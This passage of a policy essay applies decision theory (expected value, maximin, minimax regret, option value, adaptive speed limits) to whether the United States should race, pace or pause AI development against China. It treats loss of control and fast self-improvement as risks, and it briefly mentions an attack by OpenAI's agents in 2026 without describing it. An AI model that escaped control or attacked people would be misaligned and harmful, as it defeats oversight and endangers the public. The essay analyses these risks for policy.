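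Krishnan doesn't measure this friction, and Alexander's 1 percent already includes an allowance for complexity and delay that people at AI laboratories suggested to him. But friction could cause delays that accumulate. A training run that costs 1 percent more sets the leader back by a few days, whereas procedures that slow all of its work by 10 percent set it back by more than a month every year.

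Alexander's estimate is convincing for the laws he describes, but it isn't evidence that pacing or a pause would have little downside, because those are meant to slow development. The estimate also depends on an advantage in compute that may not last. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that China can't make enough advanced chips of its own to matter by 2027, since it lacks the Dutch lithography machines that the best chips require. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage sometime in the 2030s. A long slowdown that began then would put the lead at much greater risk than one that began now.

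### From a lead to a durable advantage

None of these estimates gives a value for d, because a lost lead may be regained. Some people in Washington wanted a larger lead before slowing down, but when Qian asked them how large a lead would be enough, none had a clear answer.

Recursive self-improvement could make a small lead decisive. If capability doubles every year, a leader six months ahead is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If self-improvement made capability double every month, a leader six months ahead would be 64 times as capable. That might be enough to defeat the rival's defences or take over its markets.

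The rival would still reach the same level six months later. A commenter on Strange Loop Canon points out that if several companies reach self-improvement a few months apart, the one whose systems improve fastest will eventually win, even if it wasn't first. The first company can avoid being overtaken if it uses its head start to stop the others from following, for instance by buying up the world's supply of AI chips.

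In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the writer Gwern asks what a country would do with a one-year lead in artificial general intelligence. It could sabotage its rival's computers, bomb the rival's laboratories, sell the rival the technology, or enjoy a year of rapid growth until the rival caught up. Gwern suspects that governments would choose something easy and temporary, and that people who want to race have no plan for making victory last.

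This is a strong objection to the hope that the United States would gain permanently from winning, but a weaker one to the fear of losing, because China might be willing to do what an American government would not. The value of d therefore depends on what the rival would do with a lead.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) doubt that either country could stay far ahead. They argue that AI has no finish line and that its secrets leak. OpenAI revealed little about its methods when it released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. But the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. Arbel and Tokson think self-improvement would produce a lasting lead only if its returns were exponential, and they expect diminishing returns because hardware and electricity would limit progress.

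They also name the best counterexamples, advanced lithography and stealth aircraft, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They attribute these long leads to the factories, capital and practical manufacturing knowledge that such products require, whereas AI advances spread through papers, public access to models and the hiring of researchers. But AI runs on chips made with those same lithography machines, so a lead in hardware may last even if a lead in models is short-lived. Because the hardware lead is American for now, a Chinese lead in models would be less likely than an American one to become a durable advantage. This reasoning assumes that AI self-improvement will keep requiring large amounts of hardware, and nobody has yet been able to observe self-improvement at full strength.

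In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argues that nobody gained lasting dominance by being first with electricity, cars or computers. Being two years behind normally means having somewhat worse technology, as with stealth bombers, rather than none. He thinks a few months would decide everything only in a "fast takeoff", where AI improves itself enormously within days or even overnight. But alignment would also be most dangerous in that case, because developers would have no time to correct one version before it built the next.

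He supports this partly by saying that everyone he knows who believes in a fast takeoff expects disaster, but that only describes his acquaintances. The argument about correction time is better. It exposes an inconsistency in dismissing alignment because AI is an ordinary technology and then insisting that America must win the race. It doesn't prove that racing is wrong in a fast takeoff, because d and c would both be large and the choice depends on how they compare.

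### An early simulation

In 2024 an anonymous blogger tried to put the whole comparison into numbers, out of frustration with vague arguments about pausing. The blogger's simulation drew random values for each uncertain input many thousands of times and averaged the results. It measured outcomes on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and powerful AI from a careful international project is worth 1. The main inputs were these averages:

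| Who builds powerful AI first | Chance of catastrophe | Value if there is no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, in a race | 10% | 0.95 |
| China, in a race | 20% | 0.80 |
| China, after the United States drops out | 15% | 0.85 |
| An international project | 2% | 1.00 |

Racing scored higher than dropping out, 0.754 to 0.722, which surprised the blogger. Dropping out and campaigning for an international project scored 0.748 if the campaign had a 10 percent chance of success, and 0.774 if it had a 20 percent chance. The blogger concluded that campaigning beats racing if its chance of success is at least 20 percent, but 20 was just the next figure tried after 10. The same averages put the break-even point at about 13 percent.

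Racing came out ahead because it barely changed the average chance of catastrophe. The program drew the American and Chinese completion dates separately, from ranges far wider than the one year between them, so the United States won only about 53 percent of the races. The average chance of catastrophe in a race was therefore about 15 percent, the same as when the United States dropped out, so c in the break-even condition was practically zero.

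One critic objected that this assumed the conclusion. The blogger had written that success at alignment depends mostly on how hard the problem is and not very much on human effort, but conceded in reply that effort probably matters quite a lot. The inputs were meant to suit a typical reader, and the blogger's own estimates were very different. They put the chance of catastrophe at about 60 percent, mostly through racing, and at 45 percent without a race. With those figures and the same values for success, dropping out beats racing by about 0.47 to 0.35.

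Another critic objected that the two countries' dates should move together, since both depend on how hard powerful AI is to build. The blogger changed the program and reported no perceptible difference, which seems inconsistent with the inputs. If China finished a year after the United States, give or take about a year, the United States would win about 84 percent of the races. Racing would then be worth about 0.82, and a campaign for an international project would need a 38 percent chance of success to match it.

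Other objections favour restraint. The simulation assumed that China would certainly build powerful AI first if the United States stopped racing, although a leader can slow down and still finish first. It also assumed that a China under no pressure would be more dangerous than an America in a hurry. One critic thought the opposite, and had built a similar model in which racing was the worse choice except with far-fetched inputs. Several readers also said that few people want the United States to drop out while China carries on, and that most would seek an agreement and go back to competing if China refused.

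Some of the simulation's inputs are also out of date. It assumed China was a year behind, but the gap is now about seven months by the usual measure. Its median date for powerful AI was 2037, which looks late now that Amodei says AI is speeding up its own development. The date hardly affects the result, because the simulation assigned no value to AI arriving earlier or later. The length of the lead and the assumption that racing adds no danger matter more.

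### Which input changes the answer

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see how much each input matters. It splits d into the chance that restraint loses the lead and the chance that a lost lead becomes a durable advantage for the rival. All the numbers, including the ranges, are invented. The figure for added loss of control already allows for the rival's accidents.

With the starting values in the table, d is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percentage points. Racing gains 0.12 × 50 = 6 points by preventing rival dominance and 0.75 points by avoiding delay, but loses 10 points by increasing the risk of losing control, so restraint is better by 3.25 points. The table changes one input at a time, and a positive result means racing is better.

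| Input | Start | Range | Result across the range | Answer changes at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that restraint loses the lead | 30% | 10% to 60% | −7.3 to +2.8 | 46% |
| Chance that a lost lead becomes a durable advantage | 40% | 10% to 90% | −7.8 to +4.3 | 62% |
| Points lost to rival dominance | 50 | 10 to 90 | −8.1 to +1.6 | 77 |
| Loss of control added by racing, in percentage points | 10 | 1 to 20 | +5.8 to −13.3 | 6.75 |
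| Points lost to delay | 0.75 | 0 to 3 | −4.0 to −1.0 | 4 |

Every input except the delay can change the answer within its range. The harm from delay would have to be more than five times its starting value to do so. The added chance of losing control from racing has the largest effect, and lowering it by about a third is enough to make racing better. It also has the least evidence behind it. Researchers have estimated the lead in months and argued over how many of those months a slowdown would lose, but nobody has measured how much a slower pace would lower the chance of losing control. That depends on how much safety research achieves in the extra time.

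People whose estimates differ only a little can also reach opposite conclusions. Raising each of the first three inputs by a sixth, to 35 percent, 47 percent and 58 points, puts racing slightly ahead.

Changing one input at a time also leaves out the connection Alexander describes. Someone who raises the chance of a durable advantage to 90 percent because they expect a fast takeoff should probably also raise their estimate of how much racing adds to the risk of losing control. At 90 percent, with the other inputs at their starting values, racing is better only if it adds less than about 14 percentage points to that risk. If AI progresses more like an ordinary technology and the chance of a durable advantage is 10 percent, the threshold falls to about 2 points.

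## Choosing a decision rule when the probabilities are disputed

A leader can use the break-even condition once somebody has estimated the probabilities, but people who have seen the same evidence give very different estimates, and nobody can yet show whose are right. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can attach a probability to each outcome, from uncertainty, where they can list the outcomes but have no basis for the probabilities. The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, suggests that AI may be a case of uncertainty. He asks whether the chance of AI doing horrific harm within 50 years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent, and sees no basis for an answer.

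Decision theorists have several rules for choosing when the probabilities are disputed. These rules can lead to different choices even in a table as small as the invented example, where racing scores 85 if alignment is easy and 25 if it is hard, and restraint scores 60 either way.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its probability. If p is the probability that alignment is easy, racing is worth 85p + 25(1 − p), or 25 + 60p. Restraint is worth 60 whatever p is, so racing is better only if p is above 35/60, about 58 percent.

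That figure is easier to judge when converted to a risk of losing control. In the example, a racing leader has a 70 percent chance of losing control if alignment is hard. If we ignore the smaller danger in the easy case, the break-even point is a 29 percent chance of losing control (0.42 × 0.7). By these numbers, someone who thinks racing carries a 10 percent risk of losing control should race. Anyone who finds that appalling has reason to question restraint's score of 60, which includes large deductions for delay and for the danger from a rival. At a 10 percent risk, restraint would have to score more than 76 to be the better choice.

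A leader can also choose pacing, which falls between racing and restraint if "restraint" in the table means something stricter, such as a pause. If pacing is worth 75 when alignment is easy and 50 when it is hard, its expected value is 50 + 25p. Pacing then beats restraint if p is above 40 percent, and racing beats pacing if p is above 71 percent.

People can therefore disagree about the probability and still agree about the choice. If a leader's advisers give estimates between 45 and 70 percent, all of them should recommend pacing. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty and recommends break-even analysis for it. A regulation that costs $100 million and brings between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits is worth having, even if nobody can say where in that range the benefits will fall. But the method fails when the estimates lie on both sides of a break-even point, as when some advisers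 put p at 30 percent and others at 80.

Some economists deny that a leader can avoid probabilities. A leader who chooses restraint over racing in the example acts as if p were below 58 percent. Milton Friedman thought economists could treat people as if they attached a number to every conceivable event. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from the choices of his two Labradors, but that the dogs still face real uncertainty. His reply is a good reason to distrust the inferred number, but it doesn't show that another rule would do better.

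The simplest rule is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how the leader divides them up. With two possibilities, p is one half, racing is worth 55, and restraint is the better choice. If the leader splits "easy" into "easy, and the rival is careful" and "easy, and the rival is careless", with the same scores in both, two of the three possibilities are easy and p rises to two-thirds. Racing is then worth 65 and becomes the better choice, although the leader has learned nothing.

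### Maximin and the precautionary principle

Maximin picks the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 25 for racing, 50 for pacing and 60 for restraint, so maximin favours restraint. It would still favour restraint if racing scored a perfect 100 whenever alignment is easy, or if years of tests had made easy alignment almost certain, as long as hard alignment remained possible. Because maximin ignores this much good news, using it needs a special justification.

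The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suited only special circumstances. Sunstein sets out the three features that Rawls looked for:

- The chooser has no reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees.
- The other options could have results that one can hardly accept.

Another philosopher, Stephen Gardiner, built a precautionary principle on these conditions. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With no idea of the odds, most people would take B, because an extra $50 isn't worth the chance of getting shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic. Hopster, who writes about decisions under climate uncertainty, finds that scholars of the precautionary principle all seem to agree on this requirement, though on little else.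 *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule can capture what careful people do.

Loss of control clearly meets the third condition and at least arguably meets the first, but the second is harder to meet. On the scale where 100 stands for 1,400 good years of life, the 25 points between 60 and 85 are worth 350 years to each person, and most people would care more than a little about that. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but not longer lives comes closer to meeting the second condition, if Jones is right that extra consumption can raise well-being only up to a ceiling.

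Gardiner thought climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein says that two examples now look badly out of date: the crops, and nuclear power, to which the philosopher Jon Elster had applied similar reasoning. Gardiner and Elster both argued carefully, so these two examples are a warning about how easily a frightening possibility can seem to meet the conditions.

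Sunstein drops the demand that the gains be unimportant. He roughly compares how much worse one option's worst case is than the other's with what the leader gives up by avoiding it. He imagines a technology that could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or lose $10 million. Maximin would require banning it, which is silly if the country can easily afford the loss. He thinks maximin makes most sense when the worst cases are far apart, the possible gains are similar, and caution doesn't impose extremely large losses.

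Economists have also objected that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein answers that this objection assumes known probabilities, which the chooser is supposed to lack. He has more sympathy for a practical worry. If a society faces many possible catastrophes with unknown odds and spends whatever it takes to eliminate the first, it may have nothing left for dangers that are slightly less terrible but very likely. A leader that gave up AI's medical benefits for safety could be making the same mistake.

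Much of the case for precaution needs no special decision rule. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the maximin rule a terrible idea for regulation in general, but lists four conditions under which it is attractive. Two are cases that ordinary expected value already covers: the worst case is very bad and not improbable, or it is improbable but so bad that eliminating it is worth the cost. The third is that very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. Only the last, that nobody can attach probabilities to the outcomes, requires the leader to go beyond expected value. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) also defends precaution as a correction for ordinary failings: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly catastrophic loss, and politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

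### Minimax regret

Sunstein's comparison is closely related to minimax regret, a rule that Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, credit to the statistician Leonard Savage. The leader finds each option's largest regret across all states of the world, then picks the option for which this largest regret is smallest.

| | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
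|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| **Restraint** | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| **Pacing** | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The rule favours restraint unless pacing is an option, in which case it favours pacing. Pacing is never the best choice in hindsight, but its score is always within 10 points of the best.

The rule can also help a group whose members disagree. Suppose one adviser thinks alignment has an 80 percent chance of being easy and another thinks 30 percent. The first values racing at 73, pacing at 70 and restraint at 60. The second values them at 43, 57.5 and 60. The second adviser would see racing as a 17-point mistake, and the first would see restraint as a 13-point mistake. Neither would see pacing as a mistake of more than 3 points, so both could accept it without changing their minds about alignment. A leader who settles disputes this way should watch for advisers who exaggerate, because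 the rule gives an extreme opinion as much weight as a common one.

Puppe and Schlag's version of the rule also allows lotteries. If pacing were impossible, a leader could race with a probability of five in twelve and hold back otherwise, which gives an average regret of 14.6 points whichever way alignment turns out. But no government could defend deciding humanity's future by lottery. Pacing has less regret in both cases and doesn't require a lottery.

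### When a new option changes the answer

Suppose we replace pacing on the list with a crash programme that drops every safeguard for speed. The programme scores 100 if alignment is easy and 5 if it is hard.

| | If easy | If hard | Regret if easy | Regret if hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Crash programme** | 100 | 5 | 0 | 55 | 55 |
| **Racing** | 85 | 25 | 15 | 35 | 35 |
| **Restraint** | 60 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

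Adding the crash programme makes minimax regret switch from restraint to racing, even though the rule would not choose the crash programme itself. The scores for restraint and racing are unchanged, but the regret of restraint rises from 25 to 40 because the crash programme raises the best possible score in the easy case from 85 to 100.

This is like ordering fish rather than chicken, hearing that the kitchen also has lobster, and switching to chicken. It also leads to racing, which no value of p would support. With the crash programme available, restraint has the highest expected value if p is below about 58 percent, and the crash programme has the highest above that.

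In politics, whoever writes the list of options could control the answer. An advocate of racing could add an even more reckless plan to make racing look moderate, and an advocate of restraint can add a more restrictive plan for the same purpose. For example, we can put pacing back, remove the crash programme, and add a permanent worldwide ban that scores 40 if alignment is easy and 80 if it is hard. The largest regret of pacing then rises from 10 to 30, while that of restraint stays at 25. The rule therefore switches from pacing to restraint, though again the option that caused the switch, the ban, isn't the one chosen.

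Maximin doesn't have this problem, because an option's worst score doesn't depend on what else is available. To see what each rule gives up, it helps to look at the axioms behind them. The mathematician Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied such rules through the basic requirements that each one meets. Puppe and Schlag restate his requirements, and maximin and minimax regret have these in common:

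- *Ordering*: the leader can rank all the options without contradiction.
- *Symmetry*: swapping the labels "easy" and "hard" makes no difference.
- *Domination*: an option that is better in every state ranks higher.
- *Column duplication*: dividing a state into two identical ones makes no difference.
- *Continuity*: a ranking that holds for scores ever closer to some value also holds at that value.
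- *Convexity*: a lottery between two equally good options is at least as good as either.

Anyone who accepts the whole list has already given up expected value. Symmetry rules out unequal probabilities because it forbids treating one state as likelier than another, and column duplication rules out equal probabilities because splitting "easy" in two would raise its combined probability.

The remaining choice between maximin and minimax regret depends on when a new option may change the ranking of existing ones. Puppe and Schlag prove that if it may never do so, only maximin satisfies the axioms, together with a technical condition about risks that the leader can't avoid. Minimax regret needs a weaker requirement, that a new option must not change the existing ranking if, in every state, some existing option is at least as good as the new one. Pacing meets this condition because racing is better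 when alignment is easy and restraint is better when alignment is hard. Adding pacing gives the leader a better choice but doesn't reverse the order of racing and restraint. The crash programme doesn't meet the condition because no existing option matches its score of 100.

That distinction is the defenders' best reply. A new option changes the ranking of the others only if it is the best choice in some state, because it then changes what the leader gives up by choosing something else. If a crash programme would have worked, a leader that holds back has given up more. Defenders can also insist that the list contain only options the leader could carry out. A list for one country would then exclude the worldwide ban, because one country can't impose a ban on the rest.

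The reply explains the switch but doesn't make it reasonable. A plan that the leader rejects as too dangerous is a poor reason to accept more danger. Minimax regret is better as a rule of thumb than as a definition of the best choice, and a leader who uses it should check whether the answer changes when options are added or removed. Pacing does fairly well on that check. With the crash programme added to the original three options, pacing's largest regret is 25, still lower than that of any other option. Racing could overtake pacing only if a new option scored more than 110 in the easy case, which is impossible because the scale ends at 100. The worldwide ban is a more serious threat to pacing's ranking.

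Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in the case for both rules, because the proofs need the possible scores in different states to overlap. If every outcome with hard alignment were worse than every outcome with easy alignment, a leader could obey the axioms behind maximin either by considering only the hard case or by ignoring it. The example avoids this problem because a lucky leader could do as well with hard alignment as with easy. Someone who thinks hard alignment means disaster whatever anyone does can't appeal to these axioms.

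### The worst case on each side

Public arguments about AI often describe a disaster and then go straight to a policy. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Trump insisted on keeping the American lead and said "whoever wins AI wins", which implies that the loser loses everything. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge over China and that AI companies can regulate themselves.

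Trump's and Johnson's conclusions follow under some decision rules and not others, though neither was applying a formal rule in these remarks. Maximin could support Trump's conclusion only if defeat were worse than loss of control, since a country that races may lose control. Even that isn't enough, because a country that races may also be defeated. His remark works better as an expected-value argument, in which racing greatly lowers the chance of a terrible defeat. That argument also requires an estimate of how much racing adds to the chance of losing control, which Trump doesn't give in the remark.

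Johnson's argument is more complete because his claim about self-regulation addresses the danger of racing. If companies can keep their systems safe at full speed, and holding back means falling behind, then racing is better whatever else is true, and the choice of decision rule hardly matters. That conclusion depends on both claims. Losing a competitive edge is also much less serious than a rival gaining a durable advantage, so the argument needs a further step to show that a moratorium would lead to catastrophe. It also applies only to a moratorium, not to pacing.

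Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is a prediction, though it is often read as a worst case. They think that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. At probabilities that high, expected value already favours a ban, so the case for one doesn't need maximin. If they are right, the US also has no reason to race for fear of losing to China, because a Chinese superintelligence would kill the Chinese too. By the same reasoning, an American ban that other countries ignored would save nobody.

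People who think disaster is possible but far from certain can't use this argument. If they want a ban because the risk is unacceptable at any probability, they need maximin or something close to it, so they must meet Rawls's conditions. They should also decide which kind of caution they mean. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes between deciding pessimistically because the probabilities are unclear and giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are clear. If researchers somehow established that racing carries a 2 percent chance of losing control, a leader who was cautious only because the probabilities were unclear could go back to maximizing expected value, while one who gives bad outcomes extra weight might still refuse the risk.

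A more serious problem for maximin is that both policies can end in every disaster on the list. A leader that races can lose control of its AI or lose the race, while a leader that holds back can fall under a rival's permanent dominance or die when the rival loses control. If extinction is the worst outcome, both policies have a worst score of 0. If permanent misery under a tyrant is worse than extinction, both can end in that too. The policies differ only in how likely each disaster is, and maximin ignores likelihood, so it ranks them equally.

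In the invented table, maximin favoured restraint because restraint's lowest score was 60 and racing's was 25. But both scores are averages that already allow for some chance of disaster, so maximin only seemed to work without probabilities.

Minimax regret at least avoids the tie, but the choice can then depend on tiny differences in how bad the disasters are. For example, alignment might be easy and a lost lead might bring a cruel and permanent tyranny, so that racing scores 85 and restraint 10. Or alignment might be hard and a lost lead harmless, so that racing scores 0 and restraint 80. The largest regret is 75 for restraint and 80 for racing, so the rule favours restraint. Nobody can measure the misery of a future tyranny precisely enough to tell a score of 10 from a score of 4, but with a 4 the rule would favour racing.

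Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, found the same difficulty in the strongest form of that principle, which requires regulation even when nobody can show that an activity is likely to do significant harm. He calls it "literally paralyzing", because regulating and doing nothing both create risks, so the principle forbids both. The same problem weakens the advice he gave about AI twenty-one years later. In the hardest cases, where waiting to learn more would be imprudent, he thinks strong precautions are reasonable, and "so be it" if we end up taking too many. That is sensible when excessive caution costs only money, but less convincing if it could give a rival a permanent advantage.

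Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic could settle the choice by excluding one of the two disasters, but calling a threat unrealistic is itself a rough judgement of probability. People may also be tempted to apply a stricter standard to the disaster they don't fear than to the one they do. For example, they may dismiss loss of control because it has never happened, although no country has ever gained permanent dominance through AI either. In Qi's article, the Chinese trade researcher Zhou Mi says that Americans always assume other countries would do to them what they would do to others. This reassurance bears on how likely China is to abuse a lead, but it is weak evidence because he was speaking to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. A leader can take it into account only by estimating probabilities again.

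### A speed limit as a guarantee

Worst-case reasoning is more useful for the narrower problem of regulating an AI company without knowing what it has learned about its own systems or how far it would go for profit. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, ask which policy gives society the best guaranteed outcome despite that ignorance.

The model has one regulator and one firm. In each period, the firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and can never scale back down. The technology is either good or bad for society, and scaling it up increases the benefit or harm. Scaling up also reveals more about the technology to both sides but may do irreversible damage, while waiting can also bring them information but delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and possibly much more. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it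 captures a larger share of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no tax, cap, or combination of the two, however complicated, has a better worst case than an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself, and raises it over time by an amount that depends on what it learns. The firm may never exceed the cap, but pays nothing while below it.

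The first part of the proof is that the worst case can't be better than direct control, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The second, harder part is that a better-informed firm never makes things worse. Suppose the next step in scaling up gains society 10 points if the technology is good and loses it 20 if it is bad. Society should take the step only if the chance of a bad technology is below one in three, but a firm that bears half of the harm would take it at any chance below one in two. If the firm declines a step that the cap allows, it must think the chance is at least one in two, so society would want it to stop too. The firm may also go slowly to keep the option of stopping later, and the proof shows that society gains from this as well. So a firm that stays below the cap does no harm, and the cap stops it from going too far.

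Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that a regulator would have no reason to abandon the speed limit later. Many policies that look good when a government announces them no longer do when it has to enforce them. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only one of the policies with the best guarantee to avoid this problem. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), reached a similar result for caps on research and development that change as the regulator learns more. It also found that policies without the best guarantee can do extremely badly in the worst case.

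This supports the form of regulation that Amodei wants, but not any particular speed. The guarantee covers what the firm knows and wants, but the regulator still has to start with a probability that the technology is bad, and it sets the cap by ordinary expected value. An optimistic regulator might set the cap so high that the firm never reaches it, which amounts to racing, while a very worried one might leave it at zero, which amounts to a ban. Two officials who disagree about alignment could therefore both accept the theorem and still disagree about the cap.

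The model can include safety research by letting a bad technology turn into a good one over time. The speed limit keeps its guarantee under Koh and Sanguanmoo's assumption that this change happens no faster when the firm has scaled up further. But someone still has to estimate how fast safety research works, and nobody has measured that.

The assumption about the firm's appetite for risk matters too. If a company feared harm more than society does, perhaps because one accident would ruin it, it might stop when society would want it to continue, and a cap can't make it go on. The regulator also has to be able to see how far the firm has scaled up and to stop it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the questions of who should set the cap and how to enforce it to democratic debate. In June 2026, before the attack by OpenAI's agents, they wrote that AI may still be some distance from needing any such policy,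 since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm.

The model leaves out rivals, its most important omission for a leader in a race. Nobody in the model can overtake the firm while it waits, so the only downside of waiting is delayed benefits. A speed limit in the United States would bind American companies and leave Chinese ones free to continue. The regulator would then have to count a lost lead among the downsides of a lower cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof doesn't cover that case.

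## Allowing for losses that cannot be undone

Under the decision rules compared so far, the leader chooses only once. A leader can also wait to decide until it has learned more about alignment, but only while its choices stay open. Once it has lost control of its systems, or a rival has gained a durable advantage, nothing it learns will help. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open while learning more "option value", a concept they first developed for decisions about forests and factories.

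### Why a permanent step needs a stronger case

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that a planner could either develop or preserve. A planner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, but development permanently destroys the wilderness. If the planner will know more next year about what each use is worth, comparing average benefits understates the value of preserving the land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners who replace uncertain benefits with their averages take irreversible steps too often, even if they are not averse to risk.

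The reason is arithmetical. A planner who has to decide now averages the results of each option and picks the better average. A planner who can wait for the answer picks the better option in each case, and only then takes the average. The second method never gives a lower figure:

average of the best result in each case ≥ best of the averages

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, defines option value as the difference between the two sides. It is zero if the new information could never change the decision.

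Business investment often fits the same pattern. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, pointed out that firms usually can't get their money back but can delay spending it. He and Avinash Dixit developed the point in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory costs $1,000 and earns $100 this year. From next year it will earn either $150 or $50 a year forever, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, those earnings are worth $1,100 today, so building now yields a profit of $100. But the firm could wait a year and build only if the factory will earn $150 a year. It would give up this year's earnings, and half the time it would never build, yet waiting is worth about $295 today. A firm that builds now loses the option to wait. Dixit and Pindyck count that loss as part of the cost of the investment,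 in a passage that OECD's *Quasi-option value* quotes.

In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule that an investor should commit to a project only when deferring it costs more than the information gained by waiting is expected to be worth.

That makes irreversible steps harder to justify but does not forbid them. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking, because irreversibility only lowers the benefits that go into the usual comparison. The result also does not hold in every case, and is firmest for all-or-nothing decisions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between years, but holds when information is worth more to those who have kept more flexibility.

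### Waiting to find out whether alignment is easy

In the running example, whose scores are invented, suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. The leader can race now, commit permanently to holding back, or pause until researchers establish which is true. After a pause, the leader races if alignment is easy, scoring 5 points less because of the delay, and holds back if alignment is hard.

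| | Alignment is easy | Alignment is hard | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race now** | 85 | 25 | 55 |
| **Commit to restraint** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Wait, then choose** | 80 | 60 | 70 |

Waiting beats the better of the two commitments by 10 points, which is the option value.

Racing at once now has to clear a much higher bar. Compared with racing, waiting loses 5 points if alignment is easy and saves 35 if it is hard. If p is the probability that alignment is easy, Bernanke's rule says to race immediately only if

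5 × p > 35 × (1 − p)

which requires p to be above 87.5 percent. Without the chance to wait, the threshold was about 58 percent. Someone who is 75 percent sure that alignment is easy should therefore race if the decision can't wait, and pause if it can.

So far the wait has carried no danger from a rival. Suppose there is a chance r that the leader loses its lead for good while it waits, and that this outcome is worth 30. Waiting is then worth

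70 × (1 − r) + 30 × r

which falls below the 60 points for restraint once r exceeds 25 percent.

That limit assumes that a leader committed to restraint would avoid this extra risk, perhaps because it keeps developing slowly instead of stopping. If restraint and waiting put the lead in equal danger, waiting is always better, because it can still end in restraint. OECD's chapter similarly finds that a planner who waits before deciding a forest's future does at least as well as one who promises to preserve the land forever. The leader then only has to compare waiting with racing, and waiting is better until r reaches 37.5 percent.

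Real research would leave some uncertainty. Suppose tests are equally likely to be right whether alignment is easy or hard, and the leader races only after a favourable result.

| How often the tests are right | What waiting is worth | Highest tolerable risk of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 25% |
| 90% | 67 | 19% |
| 80% | 64 | 12% |
| 67% | 60 | 0% |

When tests are right two times in three, a good result leaves the leader only 67 percent sure that alignment is easy. Racing late is then worth 60 points, no more than holding back, so the tests can't improve the decision and aren't worth any risk to the lead. This matters for anyone who wants to wait for evidence from today's models, because those models are an uncertain guide to much stronger ones.

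Information usually arrives gradually, though. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, model a planner who learns a little in each period and then decides again. A leader could do the same, and stop waiting if the research stalled or the rival came too close.

### Two losses that can't be undone

Advocates of restraint usually treat loss of control as the only irreversible step in AI, since a leader that slows down can speed up again. Fisher and Hanemann make the same argument about a polluted lake. A government that stops the pollution can let the factories resume if it discovers that the lake was in no danger, but stopping them after the lake has died won't bring it back. The permanent damage here comes from carrying on as before, so option value doesn't automatically favor what people are already doing.

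Advocates of racing point to a second irreversible loss, that of losing the race to China. The Center for American Progress quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said on September 8 that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Amodei sees the same danger, and *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects would take alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Amodei adds that even if those projects escaped the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

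Climate policy has the same structure. According to the OECD's chapter, people often argue for postponing action on global warming because the science is improving and a government can't recover the money it spends. But warming continues in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too. When both acting and waiting risk a permanent loss, option value alone can't determine whether to wait. The decision depends on how likely each loss is during the wait, how bad it would be, and how much anyone would learn.

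The two losses in the AI case may not be equally permanent, because a country that falls behind might catch up. Fisher and Hanemann's example of polluted lakes includes both temporary and permanent losses. After a city stops discharging sewage into a lake, the algae may thin out over several years, but the trout may never return because another fish has taken their place.

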